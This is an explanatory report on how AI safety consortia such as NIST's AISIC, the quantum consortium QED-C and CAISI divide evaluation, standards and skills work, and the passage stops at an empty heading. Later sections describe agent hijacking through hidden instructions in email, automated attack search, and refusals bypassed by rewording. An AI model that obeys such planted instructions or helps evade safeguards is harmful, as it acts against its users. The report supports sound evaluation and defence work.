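# How public-private AI safety consortia divide work between safety evaluation, technical standards and skills-building

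## What these consortia are and why they combine three kinds of work

A public-private AI safety consortium is a standing group of public agencies, AI companies, universities and civil society organisations that have agreed in writing to work together on the safety of AI systems. Its members carry out safety evaluation, which tests whether an AI system can cause, or fails to prevent, a specified harm. They prepare technical standards, which are published documents that set requirements, methods or vocabulary so that different organisations work in the same way. They also work on skills-building, which covers what testers need to know, how they learn it and how an employer can tell that they have learned it. Governments in the United States, the United Kingdom, Singapore, Japan and South Korea have founded or sponsored such groups since 2023.

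The first American consortium began with a public notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and standards. NIST opened the consortium to any organisation that could contribute expertise, products, data or models, and set it nine tasks, from benchmarks for harmful capabilities to criteria for workforce skills. NIST had already published the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. It wrote that putting the guide into practice would require specific improvements in the ability to evaluate and validate AI systems. It wanted the consortium to build a "measurement science" for trustworthy AI, meaning methods whose results are repeatable and comparable across laboratories.

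### Regulators, advisory committees and trade associations

A consortium cannot make rules, inspect companies or punish those that disobey, as a regulator can. NIST describes itself as a nonregulatory agency, and in the announcement it published with the notice, a senior adviser there said its responsibility was to help industry understand how to manage the risks in AI products (NIST, 2023). A company has to follow guidance from such a body only if a law or a contract requires it.

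An advisory committee's job is to give a government its opinion, while consortium members contribute labour, data, models and laboratory space and are expected to use them to produce something. The U.S. Congress created both kinds of body in the National Quantum Initiative Act of 2018, the committee under section 104 and the consortium, convened by NIST, under section 201.

A trade association is made up of companies, answers to them, and exists partly to argue their case to government. A consortium can come to resemble one. When the quantum consortium settled its steering committee in 2020, NIST announced in *Quantum Economic Development Consortium Confirms Steering Committee* that the body would provide "a coordinated voice for industry" on research spending, standards and regulation, which is close to how trade associations describe themselves. How closely a consortium comes to resemble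 a trade association probably depends on who chooses its projects and whether members from outside industry can spare the staff to work on them.

### The three strands and their products

Evaluation work produces test sets (prompts or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers), software that runs the tests, and red-team reports. In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a system behave harmfully, and the report records what they got it to do. NIST uses the term TEVV (testing, evaluation, verification and validation) for all the work of checking that a system meets its requirements and suits its intended use.

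The standards strand produces guidelines, templates such as a blank form for documenting a test, and draft standards. These drafts include "zero drafts", preliminary texts that NIST prepares with stakeholders and submits to private standards organisations. *Circular No. A-119, Revised*, the 2016 policy on standards that the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued to federal agencies, counts definitions of terms, test methods and sampling procedures as standards. A procedure for a safety test can therefore become a standard in its own right. The circular excludes professional standards of personal conduct and institutional codes of ethics, so a code of conduct for AI testers would belong to the skills strand.

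Skills work usually starts with a competency framework, a document that lists the knowledge and skills a role needs at each level. Courses build on the framework, and professional certification then attests that a person has reached a given level. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) distinguishes this from process certification, which covers one procedure, such as a bias audit, and from accreditation, which attests that an organisation is competent and impartial enough to test, inspect or certify others. The roadmap concerns AI assurance, which means assessing whether an AI system is safe, trustworthy and works as intended, and communicating the result. Assurance firms told the government that they struggle to find staff who combine machine learning with law, governance and a knowledge of standards. The government says it is still unclear exactly which combination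 the job requires.

### Why join them: an invented example

This example and its numbers are invented. A company wants to know how often its customer-service chatbot gives away personal data. A first team gives the chatbot 1,000 prompts drawn at random from a log of ordinary customer questions. The team counts a leak whenever a reply contains a private detail about a real customer, such as an unpublished home address. It finds 30 leaks, a rate of 3%. Another random draw of 1,000 prompts would give a somewhat different count, so the team also reports a 95% interval of about 2.1% to 4.3%. If the test were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

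A second team reads the same 1,000 replies and counts 45 leaks, or 4.5%. It uses a looser definition that includes any real person's contact details, even publicly listed office telephone numbers. Its assessors are also untrained. Some mistake telephone numbers the chatbot made up for real ones, and some miss an address the chatbot spelled out in words.

| What the reply contains | Replies | First team | Second team |
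|---|---|---|---|
| A private detail, in plain view | 27 | Leak | Leak |
| A private detail, spelled out in words | 3 | Leak | No leak |
| A published office number | 12 | No leak | Leak |
| A number that the chatbot made up | 6 | No leak | Leak |
| No personal data | 952 | No leak | No leak |

The two teams give the same label to 979 of 1,000 replies, but they agree on only 27 of the 48 that at least one team called a leak. Chance in the choice of prompts explains none of this disagreement, because both teams read the same replies. The 95% interval accounts only for that kind of chance, so a team can report a narrow interval around a number based on a bad definition.

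Suppose the teams now adopt the stricter definition and change nothing else. The second team's count falls to 33, close to the first team's 30, but nine of its labels are still wrong. It counts six made-up numbers as leaks and misses three real addresses, and these errors partly cancel out in the total. An engineer who relies on its list will leave three real leaks unrepaired. If the company instead trains the assessors and leaves the definitions alone, the second count becomes 42. The teams need both a shared definition, which standards provide, and the skills to apply it consistently before they arrive at the same 30 replies.

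They also need to agree on how to draw the prompts. If the second team had drawn its own 1,000 from the log, its 4.5% would have had an interval of about 3.4% to 6.0%, which overlaps the first team's. The gap of 1.5 percentage points would then be compatible with a true difference of anywhere from slightly below zero to about 3.2 points, and nobody could tell whether it came from different definitions or from chance. If the second team had written prompts to trick the chatbot, as red-teamers do, its rate would have measured how often an attack succeeds, whereas the first team measured how often an ordinary customer comes across somebody's address by accident.

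Standards and training depend on evaluation in turn. Before a committee writes this test into a standard, somebody has to show that it reliably finds leaks. The company could plant fictitious customer records in the chatbot's data and ask questions until 20 replies contain a planted detail, which a text search can confirm. If the assessors catch 11 of the 20, an industry that adopted the test as a standard would miss nearly half of such leaks. A course for assessors also needs correctly labelled replies for practice, which the people who run the tests have.

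The British roadmap describes the same problem in a real market. Technical standards for AI systems and for their assurance are still developing, and the UK government concluded that this leaves it unclear what standards AI systems, or those who assure them, should meet. Existing certificates in AI assurance are of uncertain quality, and no organisation accredited by the national accreditation service issues one. This suggests that three separate bodies would spend a good deal of time waiting for one another, though it doesn't prove that a single body must do all three kinds of work.

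### How a consensus standard is made and when it binds

A voluntary consensus standard is one that interested parties agree on in a standards organisation. OMB lists five attributes that the process must have:

- Openness: interested parties can take part on a non-discriminatory basis, under transparent procedures.
- Balance: a broad range of parties has meaningful involvement, and no single interest dominates the decisions.
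- Due process: participants get notice of meetings, time to study drafts, access to one another's objections and a fair way of resolving conflicts.
- Appeals: someone impartial hears complaints about procedure.
- Consensus: the parties reach general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity, after fair consideration of comments and objections.

In practice, a committee circulates a draft, collects comments, answers objections and revises the text, repeating these steps until most participants find it acceptable.

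The finished standard is voluntary unless an agency writes it into a regulation, either in full or by citing it (incorporation by reference), or a buyer makes it a term of a contract. Under the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, American agencies must use voluntary consensus standards in regulation and procurement instead of government-unique standards, unless that would be inconsistent with law or otherwise impractical. An agency that uses its own standard instead must report its reasons to OMB through NIST. The exception is wide, since a standard counts as impractical if it would fail to serve the agency's needs or would be less useful than another. Where no suitable consensus standard exists, an agency may write its own. In its explanation of the revised policy, OMB (2016) also encouraged agencies to participate fully in standards bodies, including by voting and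 taking part in governance.

A company that helps draft a voluntary text may therefore be helping to draft a later rule, and some parts of the text will attract more argument than others. OMB advised agencies that primarily empirical standards for measurement or testing methods ordinarily need less scrutiny before use in regulation than standards based on less objective factors. In the chatbot example, the rule for drawing prompts at random would need little scrutiny, but the definition of a private detail would need more because it determines whose interests count.

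### The case against joining them

One objection is that an evaluator wants to keep a safety test private, whereas a standards committee owes every interested party a transparent process. A test loses value once developers know what is in it, a problem called test leakage. The prompts may end up in the training data for a developer's next model, or the developer may adjust the model until it passes. If the company in the example published its 1,000 prompts, an engineer could block a leak on each of them, and the measured rate would fall to zero while the rate on fresh questions stayed at 3%. The usual solution is to publish the method and keep the prompts private. The standard fixes the definition, the sampling and the labelling rules, and whoever runs the test draws new prompts each time. This works well where prompts are easy to collect, as with a log of customer questions. It works less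 well for red-teaming in specialised fields, where a good prompt may take an expert days to write and the experts who see it may include staff of the company under test.

Another difficulty is that standards take a long time to write. Consensus is slow by design, and even a standard that an agency writes itself can take years. In 2016, NIST called for proposals for encryption methods that could withstand a future quantum computer. More than three years later, after several rounds of submissions and evaluation, one of its officials told an industry audience that the agency was still "working toward a final announcement in the coming months". Cryptographers had a fairly settled idea of what they were testing for, whereas the AI model a committee has in mind when it starts may be off the market by the time it votes.

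The same mismatch affects training, because a course needs content that stays stable long enough to teach and examine. The UK government considered certifying assurance processes but decided that the market was not ready. Certificates are static, which makes it harder for firms that hold them to change their methods as practice improves, and a certificate issued too early may imply a consensus that does not exist. The government pointed to the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, where approval takes six months to a year on average and many firms in a 2021 survey had not taken part because of the cost.

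These points are a stronger argument against putting all three kinds of work on one timetable than against having one body do them. A consortium can release a testing tool within months and revise it in public, hand its drafts to a standards organisation that works at its own pace, and teach the parts of the job that change slowly, such as sampling and consistent labelling.

The conflict of interest is harder to remove by scheduling. AI companies hold the models and employ many of the people who understand them, so an evaluator may have little to test without their cooperation. Assurance firms told the UK government that lack of access to information about AI systems hampers their work, and that the companies they audit may withhold it to protect commercial confidentiality. But those companies also have an interest in how they are tested. Regulatory capture occurs when a public body comes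 to serve the industry it deals with at the public's expense. A consortium does not regulate, but its texts may end up in regulation. Capture can happen without bad faith. In the chatbot example, the company's representative would argue for the stricter definition of a leak, which gives 3% instead of 4.5%, and might be right. But if only companies can afford to send engineers to every meeting, nobody will be there to argue for counting office numbers.

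The balance rule exists to prevent this, and OMB acknowledged that it can fail when it told agencies to look at whether fees and modes of participation keep out small firms, public interest groups and the general public. A dispute of this type reached the American courts when NSS Labs, a company that tested computer security products, sued several makers of such products together with AMTSO, a group in which makers and testers had agreed on testing standards. The defendants relied on a 2004 statute that protects standards organisations from the harshest form of antitrust liability, under which a court condemns an agreement without weighing its effects on competition. As Contreras (2019) recounts, the US Justice Department intervened to say that the court should not yet dismiss the claims under that form of liability, because whether AMTSO qualified as a standards organisation was an open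 question of fact. To qualify, a group must meet the statute's requirements for openness, balance and due process, not just write standards.

### What a CRADA lets each side give and keep

Most members joined the first American consortium by signing a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA), the contract under which a federal laboratory and an outside organisation do joint research. Under section 3710a in title 15 of the U.S. Code, the laboratory may contribute staff, services, facilities, equipment and intellectual property, but it may not give money to a non-federal partner. The partner may contribute any of these as well as money, which the laboratory may use to hire people for the joint work. A charity or university therefore has to find its own funds, while a large company can pay for some of the government's share of the work. To address the risk of conflicts of interest,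 the section also requires agencies to review their rules of conduct for cases such as a former employee negotiating an agreement with the old employer.

The laboratory may not disclose a partner's trade secrets or confidential commercial information that it obtains during the work, and the section sets no end date for that duty. An AI company could bring an unreleased model to a joint test under this protection. Results of the joint work have weaker protection. If they would have counted as a trade secret had the partner supplied them, the laboratory's director may withhold them, even from freedom of information requests, for up to five years. Since a 2021 change in the law, an agency may authorise up to 30 years of protection for information, such as nuclear technology, that could reasonably need that long to reach the market.

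The terms for inventions are similar. The partner can keep title to what its own employees invent and normally gives the government a free licence to use it. If a laboratory employee makes the invention, the partner can choose an exclusive licence in a field of use agreed beforehand. A private partner could therefore control the patent on a test method developed in a consortium. However, the method could enter a voluntary consensus standard, as OMB defines one, only under a policy that provides for licences on fair terms to everyone who needs them.

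Section 3710a does not require the partners to publish their findings, and it requires NIST to keep their secrets. In its 2023 notice, NIST promised that the AI consortium's work would be "open and transparent", which is more openness than the statute demands. This matters most when a safety test produces a bad result, because a company has the most reason to call damaging results confidential.

### An earlier case: the quantum consortium

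NIST had combined standards and workforce questions in one body before. In September 2018 it signed a CRADA with the nonprofit SRI International to lead the Quantum Economic Development Consortium (QED-C), funded by the government and the consortium's members. One of the first aims NIST set was to identify the workforce needs of quantum technology. Three months later the National Quantum Initiative Act required NIST to convene such a group. The group's goals, listed in the U.S. Code's *National Institute of Standards and Technology activities and quantum consortium*, were modest. It was to assess research on measurement, standards, cybersecurity and other needs, find the gaps and recommend how to fill them. By 2020 six companies, including Boeing, Google and IBM, sat on the steering committee with NIST and the Department of Energy. In *Testimony of Dr. Celia Merzbacher* (2025), the consortium's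 director told Congress that it had about 220 members, 70 percent of them companies.

Six technical advisory committees do much of QED-C's work. Since 2019, the standards and performance metrics committee has built a suite of benchmarks that compare quantum computers on complete algorithms, so that buyers can see what a machine accomplishes. Its mission statement, in QED-C's *Standards & Performance Metrics*, rules out QED-C setting standards itself or promoting the adoption of consensus standards for core quantum technologies. The committee instead gathers suggested requirements and benchmarks, and helps members take part in the organisations that write standards. A separate committee, whose projects appear in QED-C's *Workforce*, runs career events and surveys what employers and workers need. According to Merzbacher, a study that the consortium supported found that most jobs in the industry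 require neither a doctorate nor much specific knowledge of quantum physics, which is useful to anyone planning a course. These kinds of work overlap in places, though on a small scale. For example, the standards committee's plan for 2026 included three summer interns to work on benchmarking.

QED-C is evidence that one body can combine all three kinds of work for years while leaving formal standards to others. It is weaker evidence about safety work, because its benchmarks measure performance, and a company with a good machine gains from a test that shows it. Members of an AI safety consortium help build tests that look for harm, and the best result a company's own product can get on such a test is that no harm is found.

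## The US AI Safety Institute Consortium, 2023 to 2025

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe, secure and trustworthy development of AI, on 30 October 2023. On 2 November, NIST published the notice that founded its AI consortium. The order required NIST to produce guidelines, benchmarks and test environments, and the agency wrote that it would use the "additional resources and capabilities" of members to meet these requirements. NIST had little money for this work. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led a team on machine-learning ethics at Twitter, called the order an "unfunded mandate" in an interview with VentureBeat. In January 2024 a group of senators asked for $10 million to help set up the US AI Safety Institute, the new NIST office that the consortium was to support. Members paid $1,000 a year, which would raise only about $290,000 from the roughly 290 members the consortium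 had by the end of 2024, so members' own staff had to do much of the work.

To join, an organisation sent NIST a letter setting out the role it would play, its expertise, and the products, services or data it would use. NIST accepted complete letters first come, first served, and successful applicants all signed the same CRADA. NIST could let organisations legally barred from signing one join under a separate agreement. The notice listed 17 fields of expertise that a member might bring, including red-teaming, fairness, economic analysis and workforce skills. Members could also contribute models, data, products, infrastructure for joint projects, or space for visiting researchers and workshops.

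NIST reported receiving more than 600 letters in the 75 days before the deadline of 15 January 2024. The consortium had over 200 members when Gina Raimondo, the Secretary of Commerce, announced it on 8 February. NIST went on admitting organisations that had applied in time, and the total passed 280 by June and 290 by December. NIST admitted members first come, first served, which takes no account of the balance between companies and others that OMB expects of a standards organisation, but the membership was broad. It included Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. The member statements that NIST published at the launch also include some from METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate advanced models, and from universities, a hospital group, the oil company BP, the software trade association BSA and California's technology department. Civic Hacker, a small company, promised personnel,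 software, prototypes and memos.

In evaluation, consortium members mainly worked on how to test models, while government staff prepared to test the most advanced ones themselves. At a NIST meeting in June 2024, the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, said that it planned to build a government capability to test frontier models directly and to share its feedback with their developers. It later did so under separate agreements. NIST's chief AI adviser, Elham Tabassi, spoke at the same meeting, and her slides appear as Tabassi (2024), *AI Innovation Lab*. Raimondo had described a supporting role for the consortium at its launch. FedScoop quoted her as saying that its job was to ensure that the institute's research and testing was "fully integrated with the broad community".

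### Nine tasks and five areas of work

The notice gave the consortium tasks in safety evaluation, technical standards and skills-building. By December 2024, NIST was reporting work in five areas. The table pairs each task with the area closest in subject, though several tasks could fit more than one.

| Task in the 2023 notice | Strand | Closest area of work in December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Guidelines, tools and practices to help industry standards evolve | Standards | Generative AI risk management |
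| 2. Guidance and benchmarks for evaluating capabilities, especially harmful ones | Evaluation | Evaluations |
| 3. Secure development practices for generative AI | Standards | Model safety and security |
| 4. Testing environments | Evaluation | Evaluations |
| 5. Guidance, methods and skills for red-teaming and for machine learning that protects private data | Evaluation and skills | Red-teaming |
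| 6. Guidance and tools for authenticating digital content | Standards | Synthetic content |
| 7. Guidance and criteria for AI workforce skills | Skills | None |
| 8. Research on how people make sense of AI and engage with it | Supports all three | None |
| 9. Guidance on how organisations that build and use AI depend on one another | Standards | Generative AI risk management, in part |

Task 7 covered the skills needed to identify and manage risks, carry out TEVV and apply expertise in a particular field. The assessors in the chatbot example need these skills, but the task never had a working group. According to the slides of NIST's *A USAISI Workshop*, officials at a November 2023 workshop listed workforce among the areas where members could work together. They then proposed four groups, on generative AI, synthetic content, evaluating capabilities, and society and technology. The society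 and technology group was to handle standards and the practical use of the AI Risk Management Framework. By June 2024 that group was no longer on the list, and separate groups had been added for red-teaming and for safety and security.

The executive order probably explains the choice. Tabassi described the working groups as a way to carry out elements of the order, and her slides listed the tasks it assigned to NIST, with deadlines running to January 2025. The list included red-teaming guidelines, test environments and reports on authenticating synthetic content, but nothing on workforce skills. NIST had little money and these deadlines to meet, so it had good reason to put consortium members to work on those tasks first.

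Neither Tabassi's slides nor NIST's account of the December meeting mentions a product on workforce skills. Because task 5 includes skills, the red-teaming group may have discussed training, but NIST reported no competency framework, course or criteria from it. The consortium was working on methods for difficult tests, but there was no reported work on how to tell whether a person could apply them consistently.

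### What members presented in December 2024

Members met in person for the first time in December 2024, at the University of Maryland. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* describes three pieces of work they presented there.

The first was a voluntary reporting template that organisations could use to share data and analysis on how they manage risk. It belongs to the standards strand. The template accompanied NIST AI 600-1, a July 2024 document that applies the AI Risk Management Framework to generative AI. Readers can compare companies' testing more easily when the companies report it on the same form than when each designs its own report.

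NIST prepared AI 600-1 with help from a different group, and the consortium contributed a tool for using it. NIST credited public feedback and its Generative AI Public Working Group, an online forum set up in June 2023, before the consortium existed. That group concentrated on governance, the origin of content, testing before release and the disclosure of incidents. In the April 2024 draft, NIST called the group's process "consensus-driven". The corresponding passage of the final version omits that description but still calls the process open, transparent and collaborative.

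The other two presentations were about evaluation. One set out ways to improve tests of whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. It covered capability assessment (what the model can do), threat modelling (who might misuse it, and how) and evaluation methodology (how to design informative tests). NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) explains why such testing is difficult. A person who wants to cause this kind of harm usually has to complete a chain of tasks, and a model may help with only some of them. Physical materials and infrastructure may matter more. A simple test of the model's knowledge can therefore suggest a danger that disappears under more realistic conditions, but a fully realistic test could itself be dangerous or unethical. Few experts can judge the answers, and some of what they know is closely guarded.

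The last presentation covered safeguards against deliberate misuse, including safeguards for models deployed as a service, which users reach through a company's own system. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but NIST wrote in the same guidance that such models often comply when a user rewords the request or adds text to it. If an evaluator tests a model only with plainly worded harmful requests, even 99 refusals out of 100 are little evidence that its safeguards prevent misuse. NIST also wrote that few techniques exist for judging whether safeguards are adequate in real conditions.

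Ten months after the launch, NIST described this work as "key findings", "paths" and "next steps". That is reasonable progress for a group that had to organise hundreds of members and started with few proven methods. NIST did not report a finished benchmark, a shared test set or test results for any member's model.

### The dispute over guidance on misuse

Disagreement is more clearly recorded for a document that NIST appears to have written outside the consortium. In July 2024 the US AI Safety Institute released NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1) as a draft for public comment. The executive order defined a dual-use foundation model as a large general-purpose model that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The voluntary guidance covers deliberate misuse,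 such as developing weapons, attacking computer networks or generating sexual images of real people without their consent. Its seven objectives include identifying and measuring the risk, protecting the model, monitoring its use and disclosing how the developer manages the risk.

SIIA (2024), a trade association for nearly 400 software and information companies, advised NIST to work closely with the consortium's Task Force 5.1 before finishing its misuse-risk guidelines, which suggests that the task force had not written them. When the institute issued a second draft in January 2025, NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* credited comments from more than 70 experts and did not mention the consortium. But the second draft added an appendix on chemical and biological misuse a month after consortium members had presented work on the subject, so some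 of their ideas may have reached it informally.

Business groups objected first to how much the draft expected of the companies that build models. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) said the draft placed "unrealistic responsibilities" on them and left out others who adapt, sell or use the models. The AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and nonprofits that promotes open AI development, gave the example of a model that summarises documents. Summarising lunch options carries a different risk from summarising threats from a terrorist organisation, and the original developer can't foresee every use. NIST kept the emphasis on developers, arguing that the initial developer knows most about the model's design and controls its first release. Its second draft also describes what eight other groups can do, including cloud providers, app stores, outside evaluators and the public. This seems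 a fair division, since an app store can remove a harmful application but can't change how the model behind it was trained.

A second objection concerned feasibility. NIST had listed seven unsolved problems in measuring and managing misuse risk, but the AI Alliance argued that its recommended practices assumed these problems were solved, and wanted it to recommend research instead. SIIA proposed the milder remedy of labeling a practice "aspirational" wherever no technical guidance existed for it. Both had a point, because NIST itself conceded that best practices for evaluating capabilities and measuring misuse risks "remain in flux". But guidance limited to proven methods would have offered little on chemical and biological weapons, where the potential harm is greatest. In the second draft, NIST added an appendix on existing measurement approaches and noted that developers may not be able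 to achieve some objectives fully, in which case the practices would mainly help them make progress.

All three associations also wanted NIST to judge models by marginal risk, the risk that a new technology adds to the risks from existing technology. If a model gives dangerous instructions that anyone can find with a search engine, its marginal risk is low. NIST accepted this, and the second draft applies only to the "additional or novel" risk that a model introduces. Evaluators now have to test what people can do without the model as well as with it. They also have to choose what to compare the model with, because a new model may add a great deal to what a search engine offers but almost nothing to what last year's models offer.

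Open models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download, caused a sharper dispute. According to the AI Alliance, NIST had recommended that developers be able to withdraw access to a model, monitor its use and moderate its behaviour after release. Developers of open models can't do this for copies on other people's computers. Mozilla's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* argued that the draft concentrated on online services, while most research and development takes place on models that run locally. This lack of control is also a reason for caution, because a developer that can't recall a model has to deal with any serious risk before releasing it. NIST revised the guidance so that developers of open models could apply it in proportion to the risk, and the AI Alliance later said that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations.

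Commenters also disagreed about whether companies should disclose how they manage misuse. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported documentation but asked NIST to make clear that companies need not publish it, since the details could be sensitive. SIIA warned that the details could help attackers and that companies might hesitate to expose themselves to legal liability. The security argument is strongest for the exact workings of a safeguard and weaker for a statement that a company tested for a given risk before release, which outsiders need to hold the company to its promises. NIST kept disclosure as the seventh objective in the second draft.

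NetChoice (2024), another trade association, objected to the advice to stop developing a model that displays significant misuse risk, and argued that only Congress could regulate the development of a new technology. This is a weak legal objection because the guidance is voluntary. SIIA explained that companies still worried because lawmakers had begun to write NIST guidance into law, citing Colorado's new AI law as an example.

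Researchers and civil society groups were more favourable, though some wanted NIST to cover more kinds of harm. Stanford HAI (2024), a university institute for AI research, supported the first draft overall and called its recommendations useful and actionable. In its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of highly capable AI, commended the work and asked for future guidance on accidents and on misalignment, which occurs when a system pursues goals its developers did not intend. CDT (2025), a civil-liberties group and consortium member, found the second draft a marked improvement but noted that it did not address bias and discrimination. NIST had left these subjects out deliberately, writing that the guidance did not cover accidental harm and referring readers to other documents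 for further risks.

The business views in this record come mostly from associations, and the AI Alliance stated that its comment did not represent the views of any particular member. They are therefore poor evidence of what OpenAI, Google or Anthropic wanted, or of what their staff argued for inside the consortium.

### How open the consortium was

The notice promised "open and transparent" work. NIST's workshop slides of November 2023 added the words "where possible", but its web page for the consortium later repeated the promise without them. In 2026, FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that it had been unclear what the consortium was doing, because NIST had not shared records of the group's meetings, goals or accomplishments with the public.

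An outsider could learn what the consortium was for and roughly what it was working on. NIST published the nine tasks before anyone joined, made a copy of the members' agreement available, named the working groups in 2024 and described the December meeting on its website.

FedScoop's criticism is much stronger about results. NIST's account of the December meeting gives each presentation a sentence or so and does not set out the findings. A company could not use the reporting template from that account, and a researcher could not check the reasoning about safeguards. Admission was also less open than the notice suggested, since NIST stopped taking applications in January 2024 and the consortium was still closed to new members that December.

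The wider institute faced similar complaints. In December 2023, House Science Committee members from both parties criticised NIST over transparency and for not having announced a competition for planned research grants connected with the institute. Participants in a 2024 listening session for academics and civil society asked for more clarity about the safety institute's goals and scope (Institute for Advanced Study, 2024). Both complaints suggest that outsiders had trouble following NIST's safety work in general, though neither was about the consortium itself.

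There were good reasons for some of the secrecy. A detailed account of how a model might help someone make a biological weapon could itself help someone make one, and members could rely on the CRADA to protect commercial secrets. These reasons don't apply to a blank reporting form, or to a list of meetings and the organisations that attended.

Because NIST asked for public comments on its draft of AI 800-1, anyone can compare what the Chamber of Commerce and the AI Alliance wanted with what NIST changed. SIIA had urged NIST to develop the text further with Task Force 5.1, which might have improved its technical detail. But unless NIST had also published the task force's discussions, outsiders would have seen a revised draft without knowing which members had asked for the revisions.

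## US government testing of frontier models under separate agreements

The US AI Safety Institute did its own testing of advanced models outside the consortium, under separate agreements with individual developers. It announced the first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), these agreements gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after public release.

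In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to work on the security of AI systems and on voluntary standards. CAISI continued to test models, and on 5 May 2026 NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI had also renegotiated the two earlier agreements to fit Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan, the White House's July 2025 programme for AI policy. NIST did not say there which terms had changed. The change may have been mostly one of emphasis, since Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* described the centre's core work, testing models for risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons, as largely the same. The same article described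 the five companies with agreements as every major American frontier developer, although Meta is not among them.

### What the agreements allow

In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) listed CAISI's memoranda of understanding with developers separately from the CRADA that covers the consortium's roughly 290 members. The memoranda let CAISI share its results with the developer in confidence and waive the terms of service that bar ordinary customers from trying to break a model's safeguards. CRADAs and similar contracts with organisations such as METR, RAND and SecureBio give CAISI access to private benchmarks and data.

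Developers frequently give CAISI versions of a model with reduced safeguards or none. A model trained to refuse questions about weapons gives evaluators little evidence of its capabilities in that area. They need a version that answers to find out what someone could do with a stolen copy or after bypassing the refusals. They can then test the ordinary version to see how hard its refusals are to bypass.

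The May agreements also support testing in classified settings, where evaluators can use secret government material. Few people at a measurement agency can judge whether an answer about a pathogen or a computer attack is worrying, so CAISI brings in specialists through a task force called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). CAISI chairs the task force, whose other members in March 2026 were the Departments of Homeland Security, Energy and War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health. Their staff may take part in evaluations, and the task force passes findings to national security agencies for their own use.

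By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models not yet released. That figure doesn't show how many tests uncovered a serious problem or led a developer to fix one. Transformer's July 2026 commentary, *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, looked for evidence in system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models. The cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable credited several vulnerability discoveries to the UK's AI Security Institute and none to CAISI. This is a weak reason to doubt CAISI's influence, because CAISI shares its results in confidence and developers may leave them out for that reason.

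### A published evaluation of agent hijacking

CAISI has published some of its methods, including a test of whether AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using software, can be hijacked. For example, a stranger can hijack an agent that handles someone's email by sending a message with a hidden instruction that the agent then follows.

To measure this risk, CAISI built a copy of a Google Workspace suite, the kind of office software an agent might use. It used language models to generate thousands of realistic files and data points, so it could test agents without exposing anyone's real documents. It described its first experiments in January 2025 and released its improved code for other evaluators.

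CAISI later built a system that automatically searches for attacks by trying many, keeping the more successful ones, varying them and trying again. It then measures how much of this effort each model withstands. NIST reported that the search found strong attacks against leading models and that Chinese models were considerably more vulnerable. NIST also concluded that standard security benchmarks often make models look more robust than they are against an attacker who adapts.

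The risk from an attack depends on how many times the attacker can try. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack on an agent succeeds once in ten attempts. An evaluator who tries it once per task will report a success rate of about 10%. An attacker who can try 25 times against the same agent, with the same independent chance each time, has about a 93% chance (1 − 0.9²⁵) of succeeding at least once. An attacker who learns from each failure will do better still. A company that reports the 10% figure without the number of attempts leaves out what a customer most needs to know.

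Outsiders can rerun CAISI's office test because the code is public and the files are artificial. CAISI has also published a report on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which evaluators can test without an agreement because DeepSeek releases the weights. Publication is easiest when no one's secrets are at stake, so the published work is a poor guide to what CAISI does with unreleased American models in classified settings.

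### Why the consortium could not run these tests

Several AI companies in the consortium compete with one another, and rivals with access to an unreleased model would learn what a company is about to sell and perhaps where it is weak. The CRADA protects trade secrets, but secrecy is much easier to enforce among a few government evaluators than among the staff of 290 organisations. With its safeguards removed, the model would also be dangerous if someone malicious obtained it.

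The test questions also need to be kept confidential. Several consortium members train models, so sharing the questions with them could let the questions leak into training data. In chemistry and biology, the questions can also be dangerous, and many members' employees would lack security clearance. The consortium's Chemical and Biological Security Task Group still discusses methods in these fields, but this does not require access to a company's unreleased model.

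Technical tools may eventually reduce the need for secrecy. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in March 2026 CAISI began working with OpenMined, a nonprofit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. If such methods work, a company could let an outsider test a model without handing it over, and the outsider could keep the test questions private. Publishing a result that describes an unfixed weakness would still be unsafe.

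For now, confidentiality limits what outsiders can learn from the tests. The Congressional Research Service noted that the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about testing. As in the chatbot example, a reader can't interpret a result without the definitions behind it, and outsiders can't see the definitions used in a confidential evaluation. A smaller developer therefore can't compare its own model with the ones CAISI tested, or save money by reusing the method.

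The missing details can change what passing a test means. Sayash Kapoor, who studies agent evaluations, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight, in a November 2026 article that La Nación carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. A tester who checks only whether the booking exists may miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way.

### How lessons return to shared guidance

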